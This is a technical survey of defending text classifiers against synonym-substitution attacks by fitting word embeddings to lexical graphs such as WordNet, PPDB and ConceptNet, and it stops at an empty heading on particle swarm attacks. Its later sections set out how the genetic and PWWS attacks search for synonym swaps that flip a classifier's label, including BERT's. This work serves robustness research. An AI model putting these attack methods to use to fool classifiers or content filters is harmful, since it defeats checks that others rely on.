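# Reshaping word embeddings with lexical knowledge graphs to resist synonym substitution

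## Word embeddings, lexical graphs and synonym attacks

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and many mislabel text when someone replaces a few words with synonyms, even though a human reader would give the altered text the same label. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) measured this effect in *SAFER* on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often adapt to classification. BERT labelled 91% of film reviews from the site IMDB correctly, but only 20.1% under a published attack that swaps words for near-synonyms.

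A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its vector, and one family of defences changes these vectors. The defender uses a lexical knowledge graph such as WordNet, which links words by relations like synonymy and antonymy, to move the vectors of synonyms closer together. If "superb" and "splendid" have almost the same vector, swapping one for the other barely changes the classifier's input. The defence is judged by how much accuracy the classifier keeps under attack and how much it loses on ordinary text. Its success also depends, more than early results suggested, on whether the attacker uses the same list of synonyms as the defender.

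### From words to vectors

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) describes a classifier as an embedding layer followed by everything else. The embedding layer looks up a vector $v(w_i)$ for each word of the text, and the later layers compute a label only from the sequence $v(w_1), \dots, v(w_n)$. The later layers can be very simple. For example, one model in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) averages the vectors of all the words in a review and passes the average through a small two-layer network. BERT is more elaborate and adds information about each word's position, but it also starts from a table.

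Designers usually fill that table with vectors that someone has already learned from a large body of text. A common choice is GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, built from counts of which words occur near which. Let $X_{ik}$ be the number of times word $k$ turns up in the neighbourhood of word $i$, and $P_{ik}$ the share of $i$'s neighbours that are $k$. Their example is "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, it is close to 1. The ratios carry the information, and GloVe fits vectors to reproduce them:

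$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_k + b_i + \tilde{b}_k = \log X_{ik}$$

Here $\tilde{w}_k$ is a second vector that represents $k$ as a neighbour, and the $b$ terms are adjustable constants, one per word. Training minimises the squared error of this equation over all pairs that occur, giving less weight to rare pairs.

Subtract the equation for word $j$ from the equation for word $i$, let the constants absorb how common each word is, and what remains is

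$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot \tilde{w}_k \approx \log \frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

If two words co-occur with the same other words at similar rates, every ratio on the right is near 1, every logarithm is near 0, and the two vectors nearly coincide. The procedure doesn't take meaning into account, so "expensive" and "inexpensive" get similar vectors because both appear near words like "hotels", "restaurants" and "shoes".

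Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, show that GloVe can place antonyms close together. The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are, in order, "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", so "cheaper" is nearer than "costly", and "inexpensive" is nearer than the variant spelling "pricy". Ali, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)*, still treat telling antonyms from synonyms as a core challenge, and note that the GloVe neighbours of "small" mix synonyms, antonyms and irrelevant words.

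Some synonyms also end up far apart. Mrkšić and colleagues compared Paragram, another set of ready-made vectors, with human ratings of similarity for 999 word pairs. "Strength" and "might" were among the 200 least similar pairs according to the vectors, at least 500 places below their position in the human ranking, as were "laden" and "heavy". The vectors probably misplaced "might" because it is nearly always a verb in ordinary text.

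Synonyms with distant vectors directly threaten robustness, because an attacker can swap one for the other and move the classifier's input a long way without changing the meaning. Antonyms with close vectors cause trouble when an embedding is used to compile a synonym list. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, that replacements from raw GloVe neighbours usually change what a text means. Many attacks therefore take replacements from counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted with a lexical graph to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

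### Four lexical resources

WordNet groups English words into synsets, sets of words that share one meaning. Miller (1995) describes the relations between them, including hyponymy (a maple is a kind of tree) and antonymy ("wet" and "dry"). In 1995, WordNet held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses. Only about 40% of its words had a synonym, which limits both attackers and defenders who rely on it for synonyms.

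The Paraphrase Database, PPDB, is far larger and noisier. Software compiled it from translated texts by pivoting, which treats two English phrases as candidate paraphrases if they line up with the same foreign phrase. For example, "put in prison" and "incarcerated" both line up with the German "festgenommen". Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues reported in *PPDB 2.0* (2015) that the database held over 100 million paraphrases. When they had people rate the candidates for 100 phrases on a five-point scale, only 16% of the ratings were 3 or higher. Many pairs join a word to a broader one ("strawberries" and "berries") or to a merely related one, and a few are contradictions, so their release labels each pair with a relation.

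ConceptNet is a graph of general knowledge. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) merged WordNet, the online dictionary Wiktionary, crowdsourced statements and several other collections into a graph with over 21 million links of 36 kinds. These kinds include Synonym and Antonym, but also UsedFor and PartOf, which are of little help against synonym substitution because they link words that can't replace each other, such as "wheel" and "car".

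HowNet's founders, Zhendong Dong and Qiang Dong, instead described every sense of every word with a fixed set of minimal units of meaning, called sememes. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *OpenHowNet*, count 2,187 of them. For example, "man" is described as human, male and adult, and "boy" as human, male and child. Synonyms can then be found by comparing sememes. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, let one word replace another if a sense of each has the same sememes, which yields more candidates than WordNet does.

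Polysemy, where one word has several meanings, complicates the use of all four. Miller's example is "leaf", which belongs to one synset with "foliage", another with "folio", and a third for the hinged flap of a table. A word embedding has a single vector for "leaf", so a defender who pulls it towards both "foliage" and "folio" also draws those two together, although they are not interchangeable. An attacker with the same list can produce "the folios fell from the tree". Roth and colleagues find that such wrong-sense replacements are common and that the filters attackers add to prevent them are not very effective.

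### The attack

Write a text as $x = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, its true label as $y$ and the classifier's answer as $f(x)$. Every word $w$ has a synonym set $S(w)$, the words allowed to replace it, and the attacker may always leave $w$ as it is. The texts within reach are

$$B(x) = \{(w'_1, \dots, w'_n) : w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\} \text{ for every } i\}$$

A synonym substitution attack is a search through $B(x)$ for a text $x'$ with $f(x') \neq y$. Some researchers also cap the number of replaced words. Ye and colleagues include such a cap in their definition but mainly study the hardest case, in which the attacker may change every word at once.

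The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the text. With four synonyms per word, a ten-word sentence has $5^{10}$ variants, nearly ten million. For IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues calculated a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. An attacker can't try them all, so practical attacks use heuristic search.

The attack then depends on how $S$ is built. Yang and colleagues follow a common method and take at most eight nearest neighbours of $w$ within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Ye and colleagues take every word whose cosine similarity to $w$ is at least 0.8 in a similar space. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) uses pairs from PPDB, filtered by part of speech. These definitions produce different attacks, so a model that withstands one may not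 withstand another.

The classifier also often uses different word vectors from those that define $S$. Jia and colleagues, for instance, take their synonym sets from counter-fitted vectors but build their classifiers on ordinary GloVe vectors. Two words can therefore be close neighbours on the attacker's list but far apart in the classifier's embedding table, and the defences aim to remove this mismatch.

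The definition also does not account for replacements that change the true label. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's gender from a text. If an attacker changes "she" to "he", the prediction will change, but the new prediction will be correct, so the attack is invalid.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no text in $B(x)$ would get a different label.

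Researchers can seldom compute the exact share of texts on which a model answers correctly under every allowed substitution. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on this share, because a search may miss a damaging combination of substitutions. A proof method may also fail on a text that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound.

Exhaustive checks are feasible on short texts with few synonyms, and they show how much accuracy under attack can overstate robustness. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* reports such a check for a classifier of film-review sentences whose training had included attacked examples. Accuracy was 85.0% on clean text, 76.8% under attack and 74.6% over all allowed word substitutions, so the attack missed a successful substitution in about one text in fifty. For a model that faced changes to single characters,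 which allow far more variants, accuracy was 74.9% under attack but 25.8% under the exhaustive check. The gap was smaller for word substitution, but each sentence allowed at most a handful of changes, which is a much smaller problem than an IMDB review with $10^{31}$ variants. Ye and colleagues warn that defences without a certificate may eventually be broken by a stronger attacker.

The strength of a test also depends on which model the attacker targeted. Replaying texts that were altered to fool the undefended classifier is a weak test of the defended one, because the swaps exploit the weak spots of a different model. An adaptive attack runs against the defended model itself, with its moved vectors in place. In the usual terms, which Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) set out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, the attack is white-box if the attacker has access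 to the model's internal parameters and black-box if not.

### Why distance matters, and which distance

Suppose the classifier computes a score $F(x)$ and answers "positive" if it is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Let $L$ be a number such that moving one word's vector by a distance $d$, with the rest of the text fixed, never changes the score by more than $L \cdot d$. Now turn $x$ into $x'$ one word at a time. Each swap changes the score by at most $L$ times the distance between the old vector and the new one, so the whole set of swaps obeys

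$$|F(x') - F(x)| \le L \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v(w_i) - v(w'_i) \rVert$$

Unchanged words add nothing to the sum. If the right-hand side is smaller than $|F(x)|$, the label cannot change. Putting each word's farthest synonym into the sum covers all of $B(x)$ with a single calculation of $n$ terms.

The bound is pessimistic because a swap may move a vector a long way in a direction that has no effect on the later layers, or two swaps may cancel out. Distant synonyms therefore make errors possible but not inevitable. Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness of classifiers to similar texts having dissimilar vectors. The inequality makes this hypothesis plausible, but only experiments can confirm it.

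In a minimal example, each text is one word and each vector is one number. The vector is 1.6 for "superb" and 0.6 for "splendid", and the score is the vector minus 1.0. "Superb" scores +0.6 and gets the label "positive". Replacing it with "splendid" lowers the score to −0.4, so the label flips. Here $L$ is 1 and the distance between the vectors is 1.0, so the bound allows the score to change by up to 1.0. The score changes by that full amount, which is more than the 0.6 that separated "superb" from zero.

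Shrinking the whole table does not fix this, because the classifier can learn to scale the vectors back up. Multiplying every vector by 0.1 puts "superb" at 0.16 and "splendid" at 0.06, a tenth as far apart. Under the old rule they score −0.84 and −0.94, so both get the same wrong label. Further training will correct that error, and the easiest correction is to multiply the input by 10 before subtracting 1.0. The scores are then +0.6 and −0.4 again. $L$ has risen tenfold while the distances fell tenfold, so the attack works exactly as before. The same holds for a real network, whose first step after the embedding is often to multiply the vectors by adjustable weights.

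So the distance between synonyms should be judged relative to the distance between opposites, not in absolute terms. Suppose the classifier has to score one word at least $m$ above zero and an opposite word at least $m$ below it, and their vectors are a distance $D$ apart. The score must change by at least $2m$ over that distance, so $L$ must be at least $2m/D$. Even with the smallest possible $L$, a synonym at distance $d$ from the first word can shift the score by up to $2md/D$. To keep this shift below $m$, $d$ must be less than $D/2$. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't help, because it multiplies $d$ and $D$ by the same factor. Suppose the example also includes "awful" at 0.2, where it scores −0.8. "Awful" is 1.4 away from "superb", so a synonym of "superb" would have to be less than 0.7 away from it, but "splendid" is 1.0 away.

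Real embeddings differ in scale. Yang and colleagues measured an average distance between words of 8.54 in GloVe and 1.48 in BERT's embedding table, so their training method sets the target separation as a fraction of that average. The shorter distances in BERT's table do not protect it, given the 20.1% that Ye and colleagues recorded.

A useful defence has to lift "splendid" above 1.0 and leave "awful" below it, but pulling related words together can easily lift "awful" too. Speer and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved word vectors towards their neighbours in ConceptNet, because all the vectors tended to drift towards those of highly connected words such as "person". To keep the words distinguishable, they subtracted the average vector from every word and then rescaled each result to length one.

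## Retrofitting and counter-fitting, 2014 to 2017

Researchers first used lexical graphs to adjust word vectors so that they would better match human judgements of meaning. They were not working on security. They tested the vectors on word pairs that people had rated for similarity, and on ordinary language tasks such as sentiment classification. Attackers and defenders later used the results, often as a source of synonym lists.

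### Retrofitting

Retrofitting moves ready-made word vectors towards their neighbours in a lexical graph while keeping them near their starting points. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, designed it as a separate step after training, so it works on any embedding. Let $\hat{q}_i$ be the original vector of word $i$, $q_i$ its new vector, and $E$ the set of links in the graph. With each link counted once, the new vectors should minimise

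$$\sum_i \alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat{q}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum grows as words leave their starting points, and the second grows with the distance between linked words. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. If every other vector stays fixed, the best position for word $i$ is where the derivative with respect to $q_i$ is zero:

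$$q_i = \frac{\alpha_i \hat{q}_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij} q_j}{\alpha_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij}}$$

Each update replaces a word's vector with a weighted average of its original vector and the current vectors of its neighbours. Faruqui and colleagues set every $\alpha_i$ to 1 and every $\beta_{ij}$ to one divided by the number of $i$'s neighbours, so each update puts a word halfway between its original vector and the average of its neighbours. The program updates the words one at a time and makes repeated passes through the vocabulary. Words without links keep their original vectors.

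The process settles because the original vectors never change. A word's error is the gap between its current vector and its final one. The original vector contributes no error to the average, so each update leaves the word with half the average error of its neighbours, which is at most half the largest error in the vocabulary. Each pass therefore at least halves the largest error, and ten passes divide it by at least 1,024. This fits Faruqui and colleagues' observation that, after ten passes, the distances between linked words changed by less than 0.01. The whole process took about five seconds for 100,000 words.

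Other weights change how fast the error shrinks, but it always shrinks as long as every $\alpha_i$ is above zero. This condition is called diagonal dominance, and *Gaussian Belief Propagation for Solving Systems of Linear Equations* (2008) lists it as sufficient for the convergence of a version that updates all the words at once. Speer and Chin (2016), in *An Ensemble Method to Produce High-Quality Word Embeddings*, preferred that version because updating words one at a time gives results that depend on their arbitrary order. That dependence fades with every pass because all orders lead to the same final vectors.

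### Two words and one link

Take "superb" at 1.6 and "splendid" at 0.6 again, with one link between them and all weights equal to 1. At the end of the process each word lies halfway between its own starting point and the other word:

$$q_{\text{superb}} = \frac{1.6 + q_{\text{splendid}}}{2}, \qquad q_{\text{splendid}} = \frac{0.6 + q_{\text{superb}}}{2}$$

The solution is about 1.27 for "superb" and 0.93 for "splendid". Let $d_0$ be the original distance between the two words and $d$ the final distance. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $d = (d_0 - d)/2$, so $d = d_0/3$. Retrofitting therefore brings any two linked words that have no other neighbours to a third of their original distance.

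The swap still changes the label if the classifier is unchanged. The classifier subtracts 1.0 from the vector, so "superb" now scores +0.27 and "splendid" −0.07. A link weight above 2 would move "splendid" past 1.0, but only because the pair's midpoint, 1.1, is on the positive side. If "superb" had started at 1.2, the midpoint would be 0.9, and a strong link would move "superb" to the negative side as well.

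Retraining the classifier on the new table changes the outcome. Suppose the training texts contain "superb" and "awful" but never "splendid", and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two words in those texts. "Awful" has no link to either synonym, so it stays at 0.2. On the old table the boundary is 0.9, and "splendid" at 0.6 gets the wrong label. On the new table the boundary is 0.73, and "splendid" at 0.93 gets the right label. The distance between the synonyms is now less than half the distance between "superb" and "awful", as a robust classifier requires. A defender should therefore fit the embedding before training the classifier.

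### Effects on similarity, grammar and sentiment

Faruqui and colleagues tried four graphs. One came from PPDB. Two came from WordNet, one with only synonyms and the other with hypernyms (broader words, as "animal" is for "dog") and hyponyms (narrower words) as well. The fourth came from FrameNet, a lexicon that groups words by the kind of situation they describe. The table gives the scores of GloVe vectors before retrofitting and the change in points with each graph.

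| Graph | Similarity of 65 noun pairs | Choosing a synonym | Grammatical analogies | Sentiment of film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 89.7 | 67.0 | 79.6 |
| PPDB | +2.9 | +5.1 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| WordNet, synonyms | +2.7 | +5.1 | −12.4 | +0.7 |
| WordNet, all three relations | +7.5 | +2.6 | −8.4 | +0.5 |
| FrameNet | −1.0 | +2.6 | −7.0 | 0.0 |

The sentiment column matters most for a defender. The classifier was a simple logistic regression on the average of a sentence's word vectors, and none of the four graphs lowered its clean accuracy. The gains were small; 1.6 points is about 29 of the 1,821 test sentences. When the vectors came from word2vec instead, the larger WordNet graph lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

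The clearest loss was in grammar, on an analogy test where the task is to find the word that relates to a third word as "walked" relates to "walking". Fitting GloVe to WordNet synonyms lowered its score by 12.4 points. Faruqui and colleagues attribute the drop to the test being about syntax, while the graph adds information about meaning. Fitting to PPDB did almost no damage. The difference may be that WordNet lists mainly base forms, so "walk" moves towards its synonyms and "walked" stays where it was. The loss matters more for a grammar checker than for a sentiment classifier, which can do without much of this information.

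FrameNet did worst on similarity because its groups are too broad. One group contains "push", "raise" and "growth", and retrofitting pulls their vectors together as if the words were synonyms.

### Counter-fitting

Retrofitting can only pull words together, so it cannot separate "cheaper" from "expensive", which start out next to each other in GloVe. In 2016, Mrkšić and colleagues added a way to push words apart and called the method counter-fitting. It measures the distance between two vectors as $d(u, v) = 1 - \cos(u, v)$, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The method minimises a weighted sum of three terms, all of which Mrkšić and colleagues gave the same weight.

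The first term repels antonyms. For every antonym pair $(u, w)$ it adds

$$\max(0,\ \delta - d(v'_u, v'_w)), \qquad \delta = 1.0$$

where $v'$ is a new vector. An antonym pair at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the total, and the penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles. Nothing pushes them further apart than that.

The second term attracts synonyms. Every synonym pair adds

$$\max(0,\ d(v'_u, v'_w) - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = 0$$

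With $\gamma$ at zero, the penalty disappears only when both vectors point in exactly the same direction.

The third term preserves the original neighbourhood. It covers pairs of words that lay within a distance $\rho = 0.2$ of each other in the original embedding, and adds

$$\max(0,\ d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j))$$

The third term penalises old neighbours for moving apart, but not for moving closer. Retrofitting ties each word to a fixed point, whereas this term depends only on the distances between words, so a whole neighbourhood can move together. For antonyms that began as close neighbours, such as "east" and "west", the first term pushes the words apart while the third penalises the separation.

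Mrkšić and colleagues took synonyms from the word pairs that PPDB 2.0 labels "Equivalence" and antonyms from those it labels "Exclusion". They took only antonyms from WordNet, counting two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed. Together, the two resources produced 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words that are frequent in film subtitles. A run took less than two minutes on a laptop.

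They tested the vectors on SimLex-999, the list of 999 word pairs that raters scored for similarity alone, ignoring association. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the vectors put the pairs in the same order as the raters. GloVe scored 0.41 originally, 0.53 after retrofitting and 0.58 after counter-fitting. Paragram vectors started at 0.69, fell to 0.68 with retrofitting and rose to 0.74 with counter-fitting, a record at the time. An individual rater's correlation with the overall ranking is 0.78 on average.

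Most of the improvement came from the antonyms. WordNet antonyms alone raised GloVe's score from 0.41 to 0.52, while PPDB synonyms alone raised it to 0.46. For Paragram, already trained on PPDB, the antonyms accounted for the whole gain and the synonyms lowered the score slightly. This helps a defender, who needs antonyms to be far apart as well as synonyms to be close together.

After counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among them. The method also corrected 8 of the 17 pairs that Paragram had misplaced most badly. The eight included "laden" and "heavy", which neither resource linked, so they must have moved because their neighbours did. "Strength" and "might" remained too far apart.

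Counter-fitting also had a practical purpose in systems that take restaurant bookings by voice, which have to match "pricey" with "expensive" but not with "cheaper". Mrkšić and colleagues gave such a system a dictionary of rephrasings containing all the words within some radius of each search term in the vector space. The system scored 68.6 without a dictionary, 72.5 with one built from GloVe and 73.4 with one built from counter-fitted GloVe. Mrkšić also released the counter-fitted Paragram vectors as a ready-made file.

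### ConceptNet Numberbatch

Speer and colleagues fitted vectors to a much wider set of relations than synonymy and antonymy. Their embedding, ConceptNet Numberbatch, combines GloVe and word2vec with the ConceptNet graph. They retrofitted each embedding to the graph, joined each word's two vectors end to end, and compressed the result to 300 numbers.

Speer and Chin also extended retrofitting to words that the original embedding lacks. Such a word has no starting point, so its $\alpha_i$ is zero and its vector depends entirely on its neighbours. The halving argument then fails, because two new words linked only to each other exchange vectors at every step if the program updates all words at once. Speer and Chin saw large oscillations of this kind and stopped them by linking every word to itself, so that each updated vector keeps part of the previous one. *Post-Specialisation* (2018) handles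 words that have a vector but no entry in the lexicon. A neural network learns how fitting moved the listed words and then moves the others the same way, which raised similarity scores for all three embeddings tested.

Numberbatch set new records on four lists of word pairs rated for relatedness, with a rank correlation of 0.866 on the largest. It correctly answered 56.1% of analogy questions from American college entrance tests, against 48.6% for word2vec and 57.0% for the average applicant. It gave no advantage in choosing the sensible ending of a short story, where its score of 59.4% was within the margin of error of embeddings trained without a graph. An updated version, described in Speer and Lowry-Duda's *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2* (2017), took first place in both parts of that year's SemEval similarity contest across five languages.

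The graph accounts for only part of such scores. Speer and Chin measured the effect of each component separately in their forerunner of Numberbatch. On a list of rare words, one version of GloVe scored 0.148. Standardising the vocabulary, so that "give" and "giving" share one vector, raised that to 0.513, and adding ConceptNet raised it to 0.581.

Relatedness is also the wrong target for a defender. Speer and colleagues point out that "coffee" is related to "mug" but not similar to it, and that ConceptNet's links mostly capture relatedness. Speer and Chin erased the labels on the links, so an Antonym link pulled two words together just as a Synonym link did. They named antonyms as the case that most needed different treatment. In the 2017 version, Speer and Lowry-Duda removed Antonym and other negative relations before fitting. This removed the direct pull between opposites but, unlike counter-fitting,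 didn't push them apart.

### Which links keep the label

A classifier should treat two words alike only if swapping them preserves the label. Replacing a word with its hypernym often doesn't. For example, a masterpiece is a kind of work, but changing "the film is a masterpiece" to "the film is a work" removes the judgment that the film is good.

The problem is especially clear in natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports a rule that uses WordNet to find the answer when the sentences differ in a single word. "An animal is running" follows from "a dog is running" because "animal" is a hypernym of "dog". If the sentences are swapped, the answer is "neither". If the two words are antonyms, or share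 a hypernym as "dog" and "cat" do, the answer is "contradiction". A classifier could not distinguish the first two cases if its embedding gave "dog" and "animal" the same vector.

The rule was right for 85.8% of 8,193 test pairs, but always answering "contradiction" would have scored 87.4%, because 7,164 of the pairs were contradictions. The logic of the individual cases is still sound, and other researchers have built on it. *AdvEntuRe* (2018) uses WordNet relations to write extra training examples with known labels. *NatLogAttack* (2023) uses WordNet relations to attack inference models, and limits how far up the hierarchy a replacement may lie, since distant hypernyms produce vague or implausible sentences.

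Hypernym links also pull together words that share a hypernym. Suppose "breakfast" and "dinner" each have a single link, to "meal", and none to each other. The retrofitting update places each word halfway between its own starting point and "meal". The position of "meal" cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves half the original distance. Linked synonyms end at a third of their original distance, so retrofitting closes half the distance between words that contradict each other, compared with two-thirds for synonyms. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* counts about 3.7 million pairs of words in WordNet that share a hypernym and about 238,000 pairs of synonyms.

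The results of Faruqui and colleagues weakly support the same conclusion. Adding hypernyms and hyponyms to the WordNet graph helped GloVe most on noun similarity, but halved its gain in choosing synonyms from 5.1 points to 2.6. The synonym test has only 80 questions, so the difference is about two questions.

Lengerich, Maas and Potts (2017), in *Retrofitting Distributional Embeddings to Knowledge Graphs with Functional Relations*, object to the assumption that a link implies similarity. In their example a chain of links runs from Aragorn, a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, through a healing herb and an illness to his enemies, the Nazgûl. Retrofitting would make the hero resemble his enemies. They replace the single pull with a separate function for each relation $r$, and penalise

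$$\lVert A_r q_j + b_r - q_i \rVert^2$$

where the matrix $A_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are learned from the graph. Ordinary retrofitting is the special case in which $A_r$ changes nothing and $b_r$ is zero. For antonyms one could start with an $A_r$ that reverses the vector.

They tested the method by hiding all the links of one kind, fitting the vectors to the rest and training a program to guess the hidden links. Random guessing would score 50%. For one FrameNet relation, "Using", accuracy was 88.6% with the original vectors, 87.9% after ordinary retrofitting and 92.0% with the new method. Ordinary retrofitting, which wrongly pulls these linked words together, thus did slightly worse than no retrofitting, although the gap is within the spread between repeated runs. The new method has limited value as a defence against synonym swaps, because it makes the difference between two linked words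 predictable without making it small. A defender can get most of the benefit by leaving out every link between words whose swap might change the label.

Whether two linked words are interchangeable depends on the task. *TextFlint* (2021), a toolkit for testing language software, swaps antonyms to test programs that label parts of speech or find names, because antonyms such as "early" and "late" play the same grammatical role. Mrkšić and colleagues, by contrast, declared "Chinese" and "Indian" antonyms for their restaurant system, because a diner who asks for one doesn't want the other.

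Even synonym links aren't always safe, because a word can have several senses. WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" fits in the film review that *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) gives as an example.

### Lexical knowledge for small training sets

Researchers still use lexical knowledge to improve accuracy on ordinary text, particularly when training texts are scarce. Zhu and Mao (2025), in *Domain Lexical Knowledge-based Word Embedding Learning for Text Classification under Small Data*, began by showing that BERT's vectors hardly separate positive words from negative ones. They fed BERT 900 positive and 1,518 negative words one at a time. The average cosine similarity was 0.667 between two positive words and 0.669 between a positive and a negative word.

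Their remedy groups words by class label, whether or not they are synonyms. For sentiment they used an existing word list. For emotions and question types they collected words automatically, starting from the class names and adding related words from ConceptNet and synonyms from WordNet. A small neural network then learns to map each word's vector to a new one, with a penalty that pulls the vectors in each class towards their average. After training, the similarity was 0.94 between positive words and 0.33 between positive and negative words. The classifier receives the new vector joined to BERT's own vector.

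Accuracy rose in nearly every comparison, with the largest gains when training data was scarce. On film-review sentences, one classifier's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.2% with a fifth of the training data and from 88.0% to 89.2% with all of it. The method also works on GloVe. In a test with seven emotions, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.4% with a fifth of the data and from 68.7% to 70.7% with the full set.

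Zhu and Mao measured accuracy only on unaltered text, but their design suggests how the method might perform under attack. Listed positive words are now close together and far from the negative ones, so swapping one for another should do little harm if the classifier relies on the new half of the vector. The BERT half, however, keeps its original distances. The training also labels every word outside the lists as neutral. In the new half, positive words are on average 0.9 apart but 13.7 away from neutral ones. An attacker who replaces "superb" with a word of praise that the list omits could therefore move the classifier's input further than before the fitting, when positive and neutral words were 12.2 apart on average.

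## Attacks built on the same synonym lists, 2018 to 2020

Counter-fitted vectors supply many near-synonyms, and from 2018 researchers used these as replacement words to fool classifiers. They soon took words from WordNet and HowNet too. The attacks described here are all black-box, though most need the classifier's confidence in each label as well as its prediction.

### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, combined counter-fitted GloVe vectors with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of altered copies of the text, scores each by the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, and breeds new copies from the highest-scoring ones.

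The basic step replaces one word. The program picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours within a distance of 0.5 and skipping articles and prepositions. It takes up to eight of the nearest neighbours, keeps the four to which a language model assigns the highest probability in that context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The first generation consists of 60 altered copies of the original text. The program carries the best copy over to the next generation and fills the other places with offspring. To make each offspring, it draws two parents at random, favoring copies with higher scores, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the basic step again. It stops when a copy gets the wrong label or after 20 generations.

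The attack targeted an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, with 90% accuracy on IMDB reviews. It succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews the LSTM had labelled correctly, which implies a robust accuracy of about 3%, and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic step repeatedly, without a population, succeeded on 52%. In one negative review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes, and the classifier went from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% in "positive". When 20 volunteers labelled altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label.

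On natural language inference, the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair, which averages nine words, so there were few words to swap.

Alzantot and colleagues also tried to defend against their attack by adding 1,000 altered reviews to the training set and training a new model. The model learned to label those reviews almost perfectly but was no more robust on the test set. In *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that such training needs many altered texts, with new ones generated against the model as it changes, and that the early attacks were too slow to supply them.

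### Word saliency and WordNet

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took synonyms from WordNet and replaced the random search with a fixed order. Their attack goes by the initials PWWS. For each word $w_i$, the program tries every synonym and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true label. Call that drop $\Delta P_i$. The program also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop in the same probability when an "unknown word" marker takes the place of $w_i$. It then ranks the words by

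$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \, \Delta P_i$$

and makes the chosen swaps from the top of the ranking down until the label changes.

Saliency affects this ranking less than the name suggests. Every saliency in a text is the same starting probability minus another probability, so two saliencies differ by at most 1 and their weights by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. The drops $\Delta P_i$ can differ by a much larger factor. Consistent with this, ranking by saliency alone changed 14.4% of the words in IMDB reviews when attacking a convolutional network (CNN), which processes a few adjacent words at a time, while PWWS changed 3.8%.

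PWWS cut the CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 86.6% to 5.5%, and cut the accuracy of a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, from 84.9% to 2.0%. News articles were harder to attack. A CNN that sorted them into four topics still got 56.7% right, down from 90.6%. Much of the damage comes from the synonyms, regardless of the order in which words are replaced. Random WordNet synonyms lowered the CNN's accuracy on IMDB to 45.4%, and choosing the best synonym for each word in reading order lowered it to 10.0%.

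PWWS also replaces the name of a person, place or organisation with the most frequent name of the same type from texts with other labels. These names aren't synonyms, so fitting an embedding to synonym links doesn't bring them closer together.

### The particle swarm attack

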